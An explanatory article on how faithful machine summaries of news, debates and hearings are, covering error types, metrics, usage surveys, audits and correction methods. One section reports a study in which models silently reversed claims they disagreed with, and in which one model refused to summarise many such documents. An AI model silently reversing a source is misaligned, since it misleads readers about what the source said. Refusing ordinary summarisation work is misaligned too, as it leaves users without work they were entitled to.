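# Machine summaries of news and political events: how faithful they are and how their errors mislead readers

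## How a wrong summary can misinform

A machine summary is a short version, written by software, of a longer source such as a news article, a debate transcript or a video of a press conference. News organisations, phone makers, search companies and chatbot developers all now offer these summaries, and many people who read one never open the source. If the summary is wrong, they may come away with a false belief about what happened or who said what, and they will probably attribute the false claim to whichever broadcaster, newspaper or politician the summary names. A wrong summary is misinformation even if nobody meant to deceive, because the term covers all false or misleading information, including the deliberate kind, which is called disinformation.

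### How a language model writes a summary

Some summarising software is extractive, which means it copies sentences unchanged from the source. Extractive summaries can still mislead by leaving things out. Today's chatbots and search engines mostly produce abstractive summaries, which restate the source in new sentences. They do this with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word.

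The model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a word or a piece of one). Its input is the source plus whatever it has already written of the summary. From this it calculates a probability for every possible next word, the software picks one of the likely ones, and the cycle repeats until the summary ends. For a source D and a summary of n words, the probability of the whole summary is the product of the steps:

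P(summary | D) = P(word 1 | D) × P(word 2 | D, word 1) × … × P(word n | D, words 1 to n−1)

No step in this process compares the finished sentence with the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a similar gap in the standard way of training summarisers. Engineers trained a model to give high probability to the words of a reference summary, usually written by a person. A model can do well on that measure and still get facts wrong, because a sentence with one wrong surname can still match the reference at nearly every word.

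The reference summaries that Maynez and colleagues used were also a source of errors. They were the one-sentence introductions that BBC journalists had written for their articles, and they often contained true information that appeared nowhere in the rest of the article. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information that isn't in the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes this mismatch between source and reference as the main way training data lead to unsupported text. Developers of current chatbots add further rounds of training in which people or other models rate whole answers, which can reward accuracy directly, but the chatbots still generate their sentences word by word.

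Readers see machine summaries of the news in several places. A phone may condense a stack of news alerts into one line on the lock screen. Google puts a machine-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its search results. AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) answer questions about the news, often after searching the web, so one answer may have several sources. Some news sites print bullet-point summaries on their own articles. Readers can easily check these against the full article just below, but someone who glances at a phone alert may see nothing else. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google disables AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly on breaking stories, but shows them for searches about the background to the news.

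### Five bad summaries of one press conference

In an invented example, a reporter at a November press conference tells a minister that one of her advisers has said fuel tax will rise by five cents in January, and asks whether it will. The minister answers, "I'm not ruling anything out, and we won't decide anything before the March budget." Her answer makes a January rise unlikely, since that would need a decision before March, but it leaves a later rise open.

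A good summary might read: "The minister did not rule out a rise in fuel tax but said there would be no decision before the March budget." Here are five bad ones.

| Summary | What is wrong | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister ruled out a rise in fuel tax." | It contradicts her answer | No | No |
| "Fuel tax will rise by five cents in January, the minister said." | It credits her with the reporter's premise | No | No |
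| "The minister may raise fuel tax to pay for road repairs." | It contains an invented reason | No | The transcript cannot settle it |
| "The minister, who took office last year, did not rule out a rise in fuel tax but will decide nothing before March." | It contains an added detail | Not the detail | Yes (suppose she did take office last year) |
| "Asked whether fuel tax would rise by five cents in January, the minister said she was not ruling anything out." | It omits the March budget | Yes | Yes, but it misleads |

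The last two columns of the table show different properties, which researchers call faithfulness and factuality. A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains it. Ji and colleagues adopt this distinction from Maynez and colleagues, and note that some other researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. The distinction seems worth keeping for political news, because politicians sometimes say things that are false. A summary that silently corrected a minister's false claim would be factual but unfaithful, and its readers would not learn what she had said.

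Hallucination is the usual term for content in a machine summary that the source does not support. The first four of the five summaries contain some. An intrinsic error is a statement that contradicts the source, such as the claim that the minister "ruled out" a rise she had expressly declined to rule out. Ji and colleagues give the example of a summary that says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021, when the source article says 2019. In principle such errors are easy to check, since anyone who opens the source will find the conflicting passage.

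An extrinsic error is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the claim about road repairs. A reader who checked the whole transcript would find nothing to refute it, and would then have to ask the ministry or look for other reporting. Invented reasons are also easy to believe, because governments usually raise taxes to pay for something.

Misattribution means crediting words, a position or a claim to the wrong person or outlet. In the example, the reporter's premise, itself a report of what an adviser had said, has become the minister's announcement. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) lists swapped names and wrong pronouns among intrinsic errors, and this error belongs with them because the minister said that nothing would happen before March, but in the summary she announces a rise in January. The error is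 hard to spot from the summary alone, and a check for unfamiliar names or figures would also miss it, since "fuel tax", "five cents" and "January" all occur in the transcript. A model might produce it because "the minister said" so often follows a claim about policy in news writing. Press conferences, interviews and hearings are full of questions that contain claims, and the person answering often neither accepts nor rejects them.

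Researchers differ in how they distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors. Maynez and colleagues classified errors by where the material came from. One of the models they tested described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, in a summary of an article that named Khan and discussed the mayoralty but did not confirm that he had ever held the office. They counted this error as intrinsic because the model had combined terms from the article. It would be extrinsic under a definition that counts an error as intrinsic only if it contradicts the article. Counts of each type are therefore not always comparable across studies, even when the total counts of unsupported statements are.

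The minister's date of taking office is a hallucination that is also true, which Maynez and colleagues call a factual hallucination. In one of their examples, a model wrote that a London mayoral election was taking place in 2016. The article did not give the year, but the model got it right, presumably from its training data. The journalist's own summary gave the year too. The model's summary also named a Conservative politician who does not exist.

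Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary should be allowed to add true information that is not in its source. They supported allowing this if the additions are correct and improve the summary. Ji and colleagues found most of the literature more cautious, because the additions can't be verified against the source. The cautious position looks stronger for news. A reader who sees a detail in a summary of a BBC article will assume that the BBC reported it, and most of the additions in Maynez and colleagues' tests were false.

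The omission is the difficult error to measure. Every word of the summary has support in the transcript, so by definition it is faithful and contains no hallucination. Yet a reader would reasonably conclude that a January rise was a real possibility, which the missing half of the answer makes unlikely. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a collection of news previews for studying this kind of fault. The collection samples ten topics, including politics and public health, from a large archive of news reports with pictures. It includes only previews that a reader cannot interpret properly without answers to questions such as why something happened and how it will unfold, and leaves out simple announcements of dates or places. The fuel tax story would qualify, because a reader needs to know when the decision will come to interpret it properly. A study that counts only unsupported statements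 will miss faults like this, so its error rate will understate how often summaries mislead.

### The argument and its formula

The case that machine summaries misinform people rests on five premises:

1. Machine summaries of news contain errors that matter.
2. They reach people who do not read the source.
3. Those people do not catch the errors.
4. They believe what they have read, or remember it later as what happened.
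5. The name of the outlet or speaker in the summary lends the error authority.

The first three premises are all necessary, at least for a lasting effect. If summaries were always right, or if everyone read the source or noticed the mistakes, there would be little to worry about. The fourth has two parts because wrong information about an event can change a person's memory of it even if the person never decides that the information is true. Psychologists call this change in memory the misinformation effect. The fifth is not strictly necessary, since an anonymous summary can mislead too, but it makes the others worse because a reader who sees a trusted broadcaster's name has less reason to look for a mistake and more reason to believe one.

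Written as a product, the argument becomes:

misled readers = readers × error rate × share who miss the error × share who believe it

"Readers" here means people who read a summary and not its source, and the error rate is the share of the summaries they read that contain a serious error. To see how it works, take some numbers that are pure assumptions. A million people each read one summary. One summary in 20 has a serious error, 80% of the people who get a faulty one miss the error, and half of those who miss it believe it. Then

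1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20,000

people come away misled, or 2% of the readers. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Fewer errors would help, and so would a layout that led twice as many readers to check.

The formula counts misled readings, so if the same million people read a summary every day, one person may be counted several times. It also treats readers who spot an error as safe, though the false detail may stay in their memory anyway. Finally, it doesn't subtract the readers whom a careless human headline would have misled in the same way. Judging whether machine summaries make the public worse informed overall requires that comparison, as well as knowing what readers would otherwise have read, if anything.

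### How many people get news through AI

Surveys give a reasonable idea of the first factor, although their results depend heavily on what they ask. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 markets for its yearly Digital News Report. In the 2026 edition, 10% of respondents said they used an AI chatbot for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source. Use ranged from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest. Much of the growth came from southern and eastern Europe and from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Press Gazette noted that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

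Of these chatbot users, 34% said they used the tools to summarise news, and this was the most common use in Britain and Canada. The share who read machine summaries is probably higher, because 35% used chatbots to get the latest news and 42% to ask follow-up questions, and a chatbot that answers such requests from news articles is also summarising them.

Two surveys give very different figures for the use of AI for news in Britain. The Reuters Institute put weekly use of chatbots for news at 4%, the lowest of any market in its survey. *News Report 2026* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, put the share of adults using AI tools for news at 21%. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Ofcom asked about the past month instead of the past week, and it had broadened what its questionnaire counted as news to capture passive and incidental exposure, which raised reported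 use of every platform. The Reuters Institute counted only standalone chatbots. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports that Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and that 13% of them had used ChatGPT for news. Among people aged 25 to 34, 37% had used some AI tool for news. Ofcom had not asked the question in earlier years, so its figure does not yet show a trend.

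Many more people come across machine summaries than look for them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. Simon, who co-wrote it, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week, and that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. In the six countries with earlier data, the share using AI for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. The 57% covers searches on every subject, so it is only a loose upper limit for news. Still, the number of people who see machine summaries of news could be several times the number who say they get news from a chatbot.

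None of these figures can be used directly in the formula, because they include people who go on to read the source. Fewer than half of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the source.

### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying an error rate from one study, a detection rate from another and a level of trust from a survey can give the wrong number of misled readers, even when each figure is right. The product is exact only if each share describes the people left over from the previous step. Suppose that in the worked example the 50,000 people with a faulty summary fall into two equal groups. In one group the error is blatant, and 60% miss it and 20% of those believe it, which gives 3,000 misled readers. In the other the error is subtle, and everyone misses it and 80% believe it, which gives 20,000. The simple averages of the two groups are 80%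 for missing the error and 50% for believing it, the same shares assumed before, but the total is 23,000 instead of 20,000. The averages hide the fact that errors that are hard to notice are often also easy to believe.

People who use chatbots for news trust them considerably more than non-users do, so using the general public's level of trust would underestimate trust among the people who see the summaries. People who click through from a chatbot are also more likely than those coming from search or social media to say they want to verify the news. The formula no longer counts those who click through to check as readers of the summary alone, and the readers who remain are probably less suspicious.

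Other links between the factors make a false summary less likely to mislead. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of people who use chatbots for news as "news lovers", its name for the most intensive news consumers, compared with 22% of all respondents. They follow many outlets and are more likely than most to know that the minister had put off her decision until March. Ofcom found that only 5% of adults in Britain get their news solely through intermediaries such as social media, search engines and AI tools, so most people who see a false summary there could still get the correct version elsewhere.

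Widely read summaries may also have a different error rate from the rest. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person who asks, so a mistake may reach one reader and not the next, but a mistake in a summary on a news site reaches everyone who opens the page. An average that counts every summary equally will therefore understate how often readers encounter errors if the most widely read summaries are wrong more often than the rest, and overstate it if they are wrong less often because publishers check them first.

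## One-sentence summaries of BBC articles: measuring faithfulness

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries are wrong by comparing them by hand with their sources. They used summaries of articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's one-sentence introduction serves as the reference summary, and a model has to write that introduction from the rest of the article. Annotators can check a single sentence quickly, and the model has to use its own words because it can't do the task well by copying a sentence from the article.

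People checked summaries from four models by hand. PTGen could copy words from the article, and TConvS2S used information about the article's topic. TranS2S and BERTS2S were both transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, but only BERTS2S started from a model already trained on a large amount of general text. The researchers left out a fifth model, an early GPT, because its automatic scores were so low.

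Three trained annotators compared each of 500 randomly chosen articles with five summaries, one from each model and one by the journalist. They ignored the quality of the writing, highlighted any words that the article did not support, and labelled each highlighted passage as an intrinsic or extrinsic error. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had highlighted at least one of the same words. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to decide whether the unfaithful machine summaries were nevertheless true. The last column of the table includes the unfaithful summaries that all three accepted as true.

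| Writer | Intrinsic error (%) | Extrinsic error (%) | Faithful (%) | Faithful or factual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 23.1 | not checked |

BERTS2S did best, but only 26.9% of its summaries were faithful. Another 7.8% were unfaithful but true, so 34.7% were either faithful or true. Across the models, more than 90% of extrinsic errors, which add information that isn't in the article, were also false.

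The rule that all three annotators had to agree affects both results. The truth check covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine summaries, apparently every one in which any annotator had marked something, while the table uses a stricter count of about 1,530. Hallucinations may therefore have been even more common than the table suggests, but some of the summaries that failed the truth check may have been true but disputed.

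### What the models learned from journalists

The journalists did slightly worse than BERTS2S on this test because their introductions often contained a full name, a year or a job title that the rest of the article did not repeat. Some of their wording counted as an intrinsic error. For example, "President Obama" is an intrinsic error if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. The researchers assumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

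The models copied the journalists' habit of adding material from outside the article, doing so in between 63% and 72% of their summaries, compared with 73% of the journalists'. A journalist who adds a first name usually knows it, whereas a model supplies one that often appears in similar sentences. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but PTGen's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The leader of UKIP at the time was Nigel Farage, so the model had presumably learned that "Nigel" tends to follow "UKIP leader".

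These results are out of date as a measure of how often machines err, because the models were small and a current chatbot can follow an instruction to use only the article. Most testing is still based on the annotators' two checks, for faithfulness and for factuality.

### Why word overlap misses a dropped "not"

Checking by hand is slow, so for years researchers relied on ROUGE, a family of scores that compare a machine summary with a human one. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words they share:

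ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in machine summary + words in human summary)

Suppose the human summary of the fuel tax story is "The minister did not rule out a rise in fuel tax" (11 words). A machine summary that drops "not" has 10 words, all of them shared, so it scores 2 × 10 / 21, or 0.95. If the machine keeps "not" but changes "minister" to "chancellor", the score is 0.91. The accurate summary "A rise in fuel tax remains possible, the minister said" shares only seven words and scores 0.67. The version without "not" also scores higher than this accurate summary on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, by 0.84 to 0.53. Both scores treat every word as equally important, even though dropping "not" reverses the meaning for a reader.

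ROUGE-1 was also a poor measure of faithfulness for the BBC articles. The sentence about Nigel Goldsmith's election scored 45.7 out of 100, well above PTGen's average of 30.0. Across the whole test, ROUGE-1 scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

An entailment score did better, with a correlation of 0.43. It comes from a classifier trained to decide whether one text entails another (if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicts it, or does neither. Unlike ROUGE, it compares the summary with the article and needs no human summary. The 2020 version was crude because it was trained on pairs of single sentences. It labelled 20% of the journalists' summaries as contradicting their articles, nearly three times the share in which annotators found intrinsic errors. Even so, when Maynez and colleagues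 used it to pick the best of the four models' summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% to 31.5%. They also pointed out that a model could score highly for faithfulness by always copying the article's first sentence, which the article entails, even if that sentence conveyed little.

### Scoring claim by claim

Researchers now usually have a language model do what the annotators did. It splits the summary into separate statements, compares each with the source, and counts the failures. Take this summary of the press conference: "The minister, who took office last year, ruled out a rise in fuel tax. She said there would be no decision before the March budget." It makes three claims:

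1. The minister took office last year. (The transcript neither supports nor contradicts this.)
2. The minister ruled out a rise in fuel tax. (The transcript contradicts this.)
3. The minister said there would be no decision before the March budget. (The transcript supports this.)

One of the three claims passes, so the summary scores 33%. The third claim begins with "The minister" because the software has to replace "she" before anyone can check the claim by itself. The score depends on how finely the software splits the text. If it treated each sentence as one unit, the first would fail, the second would pass, and the summary would score 50%.

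In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited a large set of news summaries sentence by sentence. They used GPT-5.5 to label each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and its labels agreed with human ones on 94% of 880 test sentences. Other researchers have adapted the procedure to score debates speaker by speaker or to check a search engine's answers against the web pages they cite.

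A model that acts as judge makes its own mistakes, and to study them researchers need examples in which they know what is wrong. FRANK, a benchmark from 2021, sorts the errors in summaries into types. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, list four broad ones, which the press conference can illustrate:

| Type of error | Example |
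|---|---|
| Entity (wrong person or thing) | "The adviser did not rule out a rise in fuel tax." |
| Predicate (wrong action or relation) | "The minister ruled out a rise in fuel tax." |
| Circumstance (wrong time, place or amount) | "There will be no decision before the May budget." |
| Discourse (wrong connection between statements) | "The minister did not rule out a rise because there will be no decision before March." |

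The discourse error is probably the hardest for software to catch, since each half of the sentence is right and only "because" is wrong.

SummEdits, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether a checker can detect such small changes. A language model slightly altered a faithful summary, such as by swapping a name, inserting a negation or replacing a word. A human annotator then decided whether the altered version was still consistent with the source, since some replacements are harmless. The true and false versions are equally fluent and almost identical in wording, so a checker has to find the relevant passage in the source to tell them apart.

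A checker that does well on SummEdits may not do well on the errors that models make by themselves. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, built a checker that judges unfinished sentences. They tested it on SummEdits news summaries and on hallucinations that people had marked in ordinary machine summaries. Its F1 score was 78.1 on SummEdits and 47.6 on the ordinary summaries. F1 combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Part of the gap may arise because they balanced the SummEdits set between good and bad examples, and F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer.

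A checker can also prevent errors by comparing unfinished sentences with the source, a step that ordinary word-by-word writing lacks. In an example from Harary and colleagues, a model was about to give a former goalkeeper the first name "Jeremy", which the article did not support. The checker lowered the probability of that word, and the model wrote "Nicky" instead. With the checker, a model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) matched the faithfulness of one with 8 billion.

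### Human and machine summaries compared

By 2023, language models could write good summaries without special training. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had annotators count the hallucinated sentences in summaries by GPT-4 and by people, using 50 recent examples for each of five tasks. For single news articles, they found 8 in GPT-4's summaries and 13 in the human ones. For groups of articles on the same event, they found 5 in GPT-4's and 62 in the human ones. GPT-4's summaries of dialogue and computer code also had fewer than the human ones. GPT-4 had more only when summarising English articles in Chinese, with 16 compared with 15 for people.

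Of the 62 hallucinations counted in the human summaries, 73% were extrinsic. The annotators did not check whether these additions were true, so the count may include accurate statements. The human summaries came from sources like those of older datasets, so they probably contained background information for the same reason as the BBC introductions. For single articles, the difference was five sentences across 50 summaries, which is too small to establish that GPT-4 was better, but it does suggest that GPT-4 was no worse than the people who wrote those particular summaries.

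In a reply titled *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but slightly lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence. Liu and colleagues argued that a single overall preference can hide this trade-off, because fluent writing makes a summary seem better in general.

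They also objected to checking summaries against the source alone. People tend to add outside information to explain the context, whereas models more often invent it, and a source-only check penalises both equally. When they tested claims against outside evidence, the human summaries scored higher on all four automatic measures they tried. This is a good objection, but it can't explain everything, because even with source-only checking the human summaries fell below the models' average on just one of the five datasets, which consisted of popular science. Only one dataset was news, and the others included Chinese fiction and European Union law.

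By contrast, in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human summaries of media interviews scored 76.9 for faithfulness, while the models scored between 93.4 and 96.4, with GPT-5 the highest. But the human summaries scored only 17.7 for completeness, which suggests that many were short introductions not meant to cover the whole conversation.

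The quality of the human summaries probably explains much of this disagreement. Researchers often use the text a website printed above an article or transcript as the human summary, and a current model can easily be more faithful than that. When Liu and colleagues also commissioned new summaries, the human advantage grew on every dataset.

### Current models with the source supplied

The audit by Xia and colleagues gives the best picture of ordinary news summaries in 2026. In February and March, they used software to open 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in three browsers and summarize them with each browser's own summary feature, which produced 41,331 summaries.

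| Browser | Supported sentences (%) | Contradicted (%) | Unverifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4 | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| Google Chrome | 76.6 | 3.3 | 20.1 |
| Average | 82.8 | 2.5 | 14.7 |

Accuracy hardly varied between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In a closer reading of 90 summaries, most failures were loose wording or added background, and the background tended to be true. Fewer than 1% of all sentences contained an invented claim that the article neither supported nor implied.

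These are rates per sentence, but the formula uses a rate per summary. The 90 summaries had about ten sentences each. If contradicted sentences were spread at random, the share of summaries with at least one would be 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same summaries. Many of the contradictions were also trivial, such as a plural where the article had a singular. We therefore can't calculate the share of summaries with a serious error from the audit, though it gives good reason to think this share is far below the rates of 2020.

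A summary can also change an article even when each of its sentences passes a check. On average, 56.1% of articles that expressed anger had summaries that expressed less of it. Edge moderated the political slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. If the news is that a senator made a furious speech, a calmer summary leaves out part of what happened, though a reader may prefer its tone.

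Models make more errors when summarizing harder texts. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, tests models on more than 7,700 articles, about half of them complex material such as technical manuals. Its prompt tells the model to use only the passage supplied. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. When the company introduced this version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3% of summaries, while Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%. These figures are uncertain because they depend on one automatic detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by the company's own researchers, describes the limits of such detectors and reports better results from a language model guided by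 examples of human-marked hallucinations.

These figures are not comparable with hallucination rates from tests in which a model answers factual questions without a source document. Those tests measure how much factual information the model has learned and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information. A model that does well on them can still misreport an article it is given, sometimes because it relies on information from its training instead of the article.

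### When a model disagrees with its source

A language model may change a claim in its source because the claim conflicts with its training. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied this with 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in a pair were the same except for their central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. Each presented its claim as the finding of a large study. The researchers then measured the gap:

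gap = faithful share for accepted claims − faithful share for rejected claims

Every model summarised documents less faithfully when it did not accept the claim, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised about 99% of the documents faithfully when it accepted the claim and 66.7% when it did not. An inability to summarise can't explain the lower figure, because the documents were otherwise identical. Models were also free to object openly, since a summary still counted as faithful if it included a clearly separate warning that the claim was false.

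Not all of the unfaithful third was misinformation, because refusals also counted as unfaithful. On documents about health, science and social bias, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the rejected claims and silently reversed only 1.3%. A refusal is unhelpful, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief about the document. A version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, silently reversed 46.9%, which would leave readers believing the opposite of what the document said.

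The reversals seem to come largely from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. The same Tulu model was faithful on 90.9% of these documents before this stage and 36.3% afterwards. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs penalised faithful summaries of harmful claims and that the model generalised from this. Safety examples can't be the whole cause, because a gap also appeared without them in the training data.

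The results are partly reassuring for political news. On disputed political, moral and scientific questions, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time when asked directly for a summary. This suggests that models will usually summarize a politician's opinion faithfully but are more likely to misreport a politician's false statement about a vaccine. However, the documents were written like research reports, and models may summarize a false claim more faithfully when it begins with "the senator said".

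### Checking and correcting summaries automatically

A publisher that can't retrain a model can still check its summaries before anyone reads them. The August 2026 method from Xie and Ni does this with several models and several sources of evidence:

1. One language model, Qwen-Plus, lists up to ten checkable claims in the summary.
2. For each claim, software collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, three Wikipedia introductions and five web search results.
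3. Two models from other companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.
4. The software averages the two ratings and flags any claim above 0.5.
5. Qwen-Plus rewrites only the flagged words, and the process repeats up to three times, until no claim is above 0.5.

Using models from different companies makes sense, since a model may overlook its own mistakes. So does correcting a summary when a single claim is flagged, because an average could hide one serious error among several correct statements. The evidence given to the judges is a weaker part of the method. If an error concerns something after the article's first 2,000 characters, the two judges may never see the relevant passage. Wikipedia and the web can show whether a claim is true, but not whether the article made it. If a minister gave a false figure and the summary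 reported it correctly, this method might replace it with the true one.

On 100 news examples from SummEdits, 43 faithful and 57 altered, the method raised the average factuality score by just one point, from 81 to 82 out of 100. It left the faithful summaries alone, which is valuable, but the score of the altered ones rose only from 67 to 69, so most of the errors evidently remained. Xie and Ni emphasise that an earlier correction method using Bing scored 60, but they took that figure from another study. In their own test the uncorrected summaries scored 81, so the two methods' scores are probably not comparable. When they replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the system made no corrections in any of the 100 examples.

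Their human evaluation looks much better. Three evaluators with graduate training in journalism, communication or information science rated the original and corrected versions of 50 summaries from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. Average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 and credibility from 3.69 to 4.05, while readability barely changed. These gains are hard to explain if the method altered only a small fraction of the summaries, as it did in the main test. A rise of 0.36 across 50 summaries is 18 points in total, so 18 summaries would have to improve by one point each, or at least five by nearly the maximum of four points. Unless the 50 summaries included unusually many corrections, some of the improvement must come from evaluators giving different marks to identical texts.

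## Debates, hearings and press conferences

A news article about a debate is already a kind of summary, in which a journalist has worked out who said what, dropped the interruptions and put the main news at the top. Software that summarizes the debate itself has to do all this from a transcript, which is usually far longer than an article. In a collection of Brazilian public hearings, the average transcript has about 18,000 words, while the average news article about a hearing has 627.

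Researchers have tested machine summaries of televised debates, parliamentary debates, public hearings and council meetings. None of the tests described below used press conferences, so any conclusion about those is an inference from similar events. Hearings are probably the closest, because people answer questions in both. A press conference is usually shorter and has only one or two people answering, so confusing a question with its answer is a greater danger than leaving out a speaker.

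### Why speech is harder to summarise

Errors can enter before the summariser starts. The Online Journalism Awards describe a San Francisco Chronicle tool that downloads recordings of public meetings, transcribes them with OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, and lets reporters ask a language model for a summary. If the speech recogniser writes "can" where a speaker said "can't", the summary will probably repeat the mistake. A program that checks summaries against transcripts can't catch this, because the summary matches the transcript, so someone has to check the recording. The software may also have to detect when the speaker changes. If it misplaces the change, it can attribute the end of a reporter's question to the minister who answers it.

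The French, Brazilian and European studies below used official transcripts or ones that people had typed and corrected, so they do not measure these errors. Their error rates probably understate how often tools that start from a recording make mistakes.

Even a perfect transcript can be hard to follow. "That won't work" may be a reply to something a rival said several turns earlier, and an interruption can split a sentence in two. Written news has some of the same problems. Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2022) studied 633 news articles in *SUMREN* and found that reported statements made up 45% of the text. One person's statements often appeared in several parts of an article, with the speaker's name in one place and only "she" or a job title in another. Summaries agreed better with the articles when software first found the statements, identified who made each one and grouped them by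 speaker. Pronouns are harder to resolve in a live transcript because no journalist has added the names.

Questions cause a different problem because a summary can attribute the questioner's words to the person answering, as when the reporter's premise became the minister's announcement in the invented press conference. An answer such as "yes" or "partly" means nothing without the question, so the summariser has to use the questioner's words to report it. Using them is fair if the answer was "yes", but not if it was "I'm not ruling anything out." *PUBLICHEARINGBR* (Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues, 2024) points out that some of a participant's opinions have to be inferred from agreement or disagreement with someone else.

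Politicians often hedge on purpose. A summariser that has to save words may shorten "We have no plans to do that at present" to "the government has no plans to do that", which is slightly stronger than what the speaker was willing to say. A few such changes can turn a non-committal answer into a promise.

Speakers' titles also go out of date, so if the transcript gives only a surname, a model may add a title that the person did not hold at the time of the debate.

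### French debates and Brazilian hearings

Several of these problems appeared in a test of early chatbots. For *FREDSum*, Rennard, Shang and colleagues (2023) collected 18 French political debates from between 1974 and 2023, transcribed them by hand and divided them by topic. They compared human summaries with those of three models: BARThez (an older French summariser), Open Assistant (an open chatbot) and the free version of ChatGPT from May 2023. They sorted what the models made up into five types.

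| Type of invention | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete invention | The summary introduces a television interview that does not appear in the transcript |
| Wrong speaker or scale | A politician proposes 35,000 new prison places, when the number was different or a rival proposed them |
| Information from outside | A speaker receives a title that is wrong or no longer current |
| Confusing references | "We will raise it" becomes a rise in the retirement age, when the speaker meant the required years of contributions |
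| Missed irony | A speaker who agreed sarcastically appears to agree sincerely |

BARThez tended to invent content outright, and Open Assistant tended to mix up speakers or numbers. ChatGPT tended to add titles and sometimes missed irony. The few errors in the human summaries also came from confusing references.

Annotators read summaries of 50 debates and found hallucinations in 48 of BARThez's, 40 of Open Assistant's and 19 of ChatGPT's. In each of the three sets of human summaries written in the writers' own words, they found one or two. ChatGPT still averaged 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, because the annotators gave a 4 to summaries whose only errors were ones a person might make from ambiguous wording. If its 31 summaries without hallucinations all scored 5, the other 19 averaged about 3.7, so some must have scored below 4, the range in which a changed point starts to confuse the reader.

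These counts are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023. The types of error are more useful. A modern chatbot is unlikely to invent a whole television programme, but it could still report a sarcastic "what a wonderful idea" as sincere, because the two look the same in a transcript. A checker that compares the summary with the transcript claim by claim may miss this error, because the words "wonderful idea" appear in the transcript. Copying sentences unchanged doesn't solve the problem either, because a remark can mislead without its context. The human extractive summaries contained no hallucinations, but the annotators were told to include enough context for each remark to make sense.

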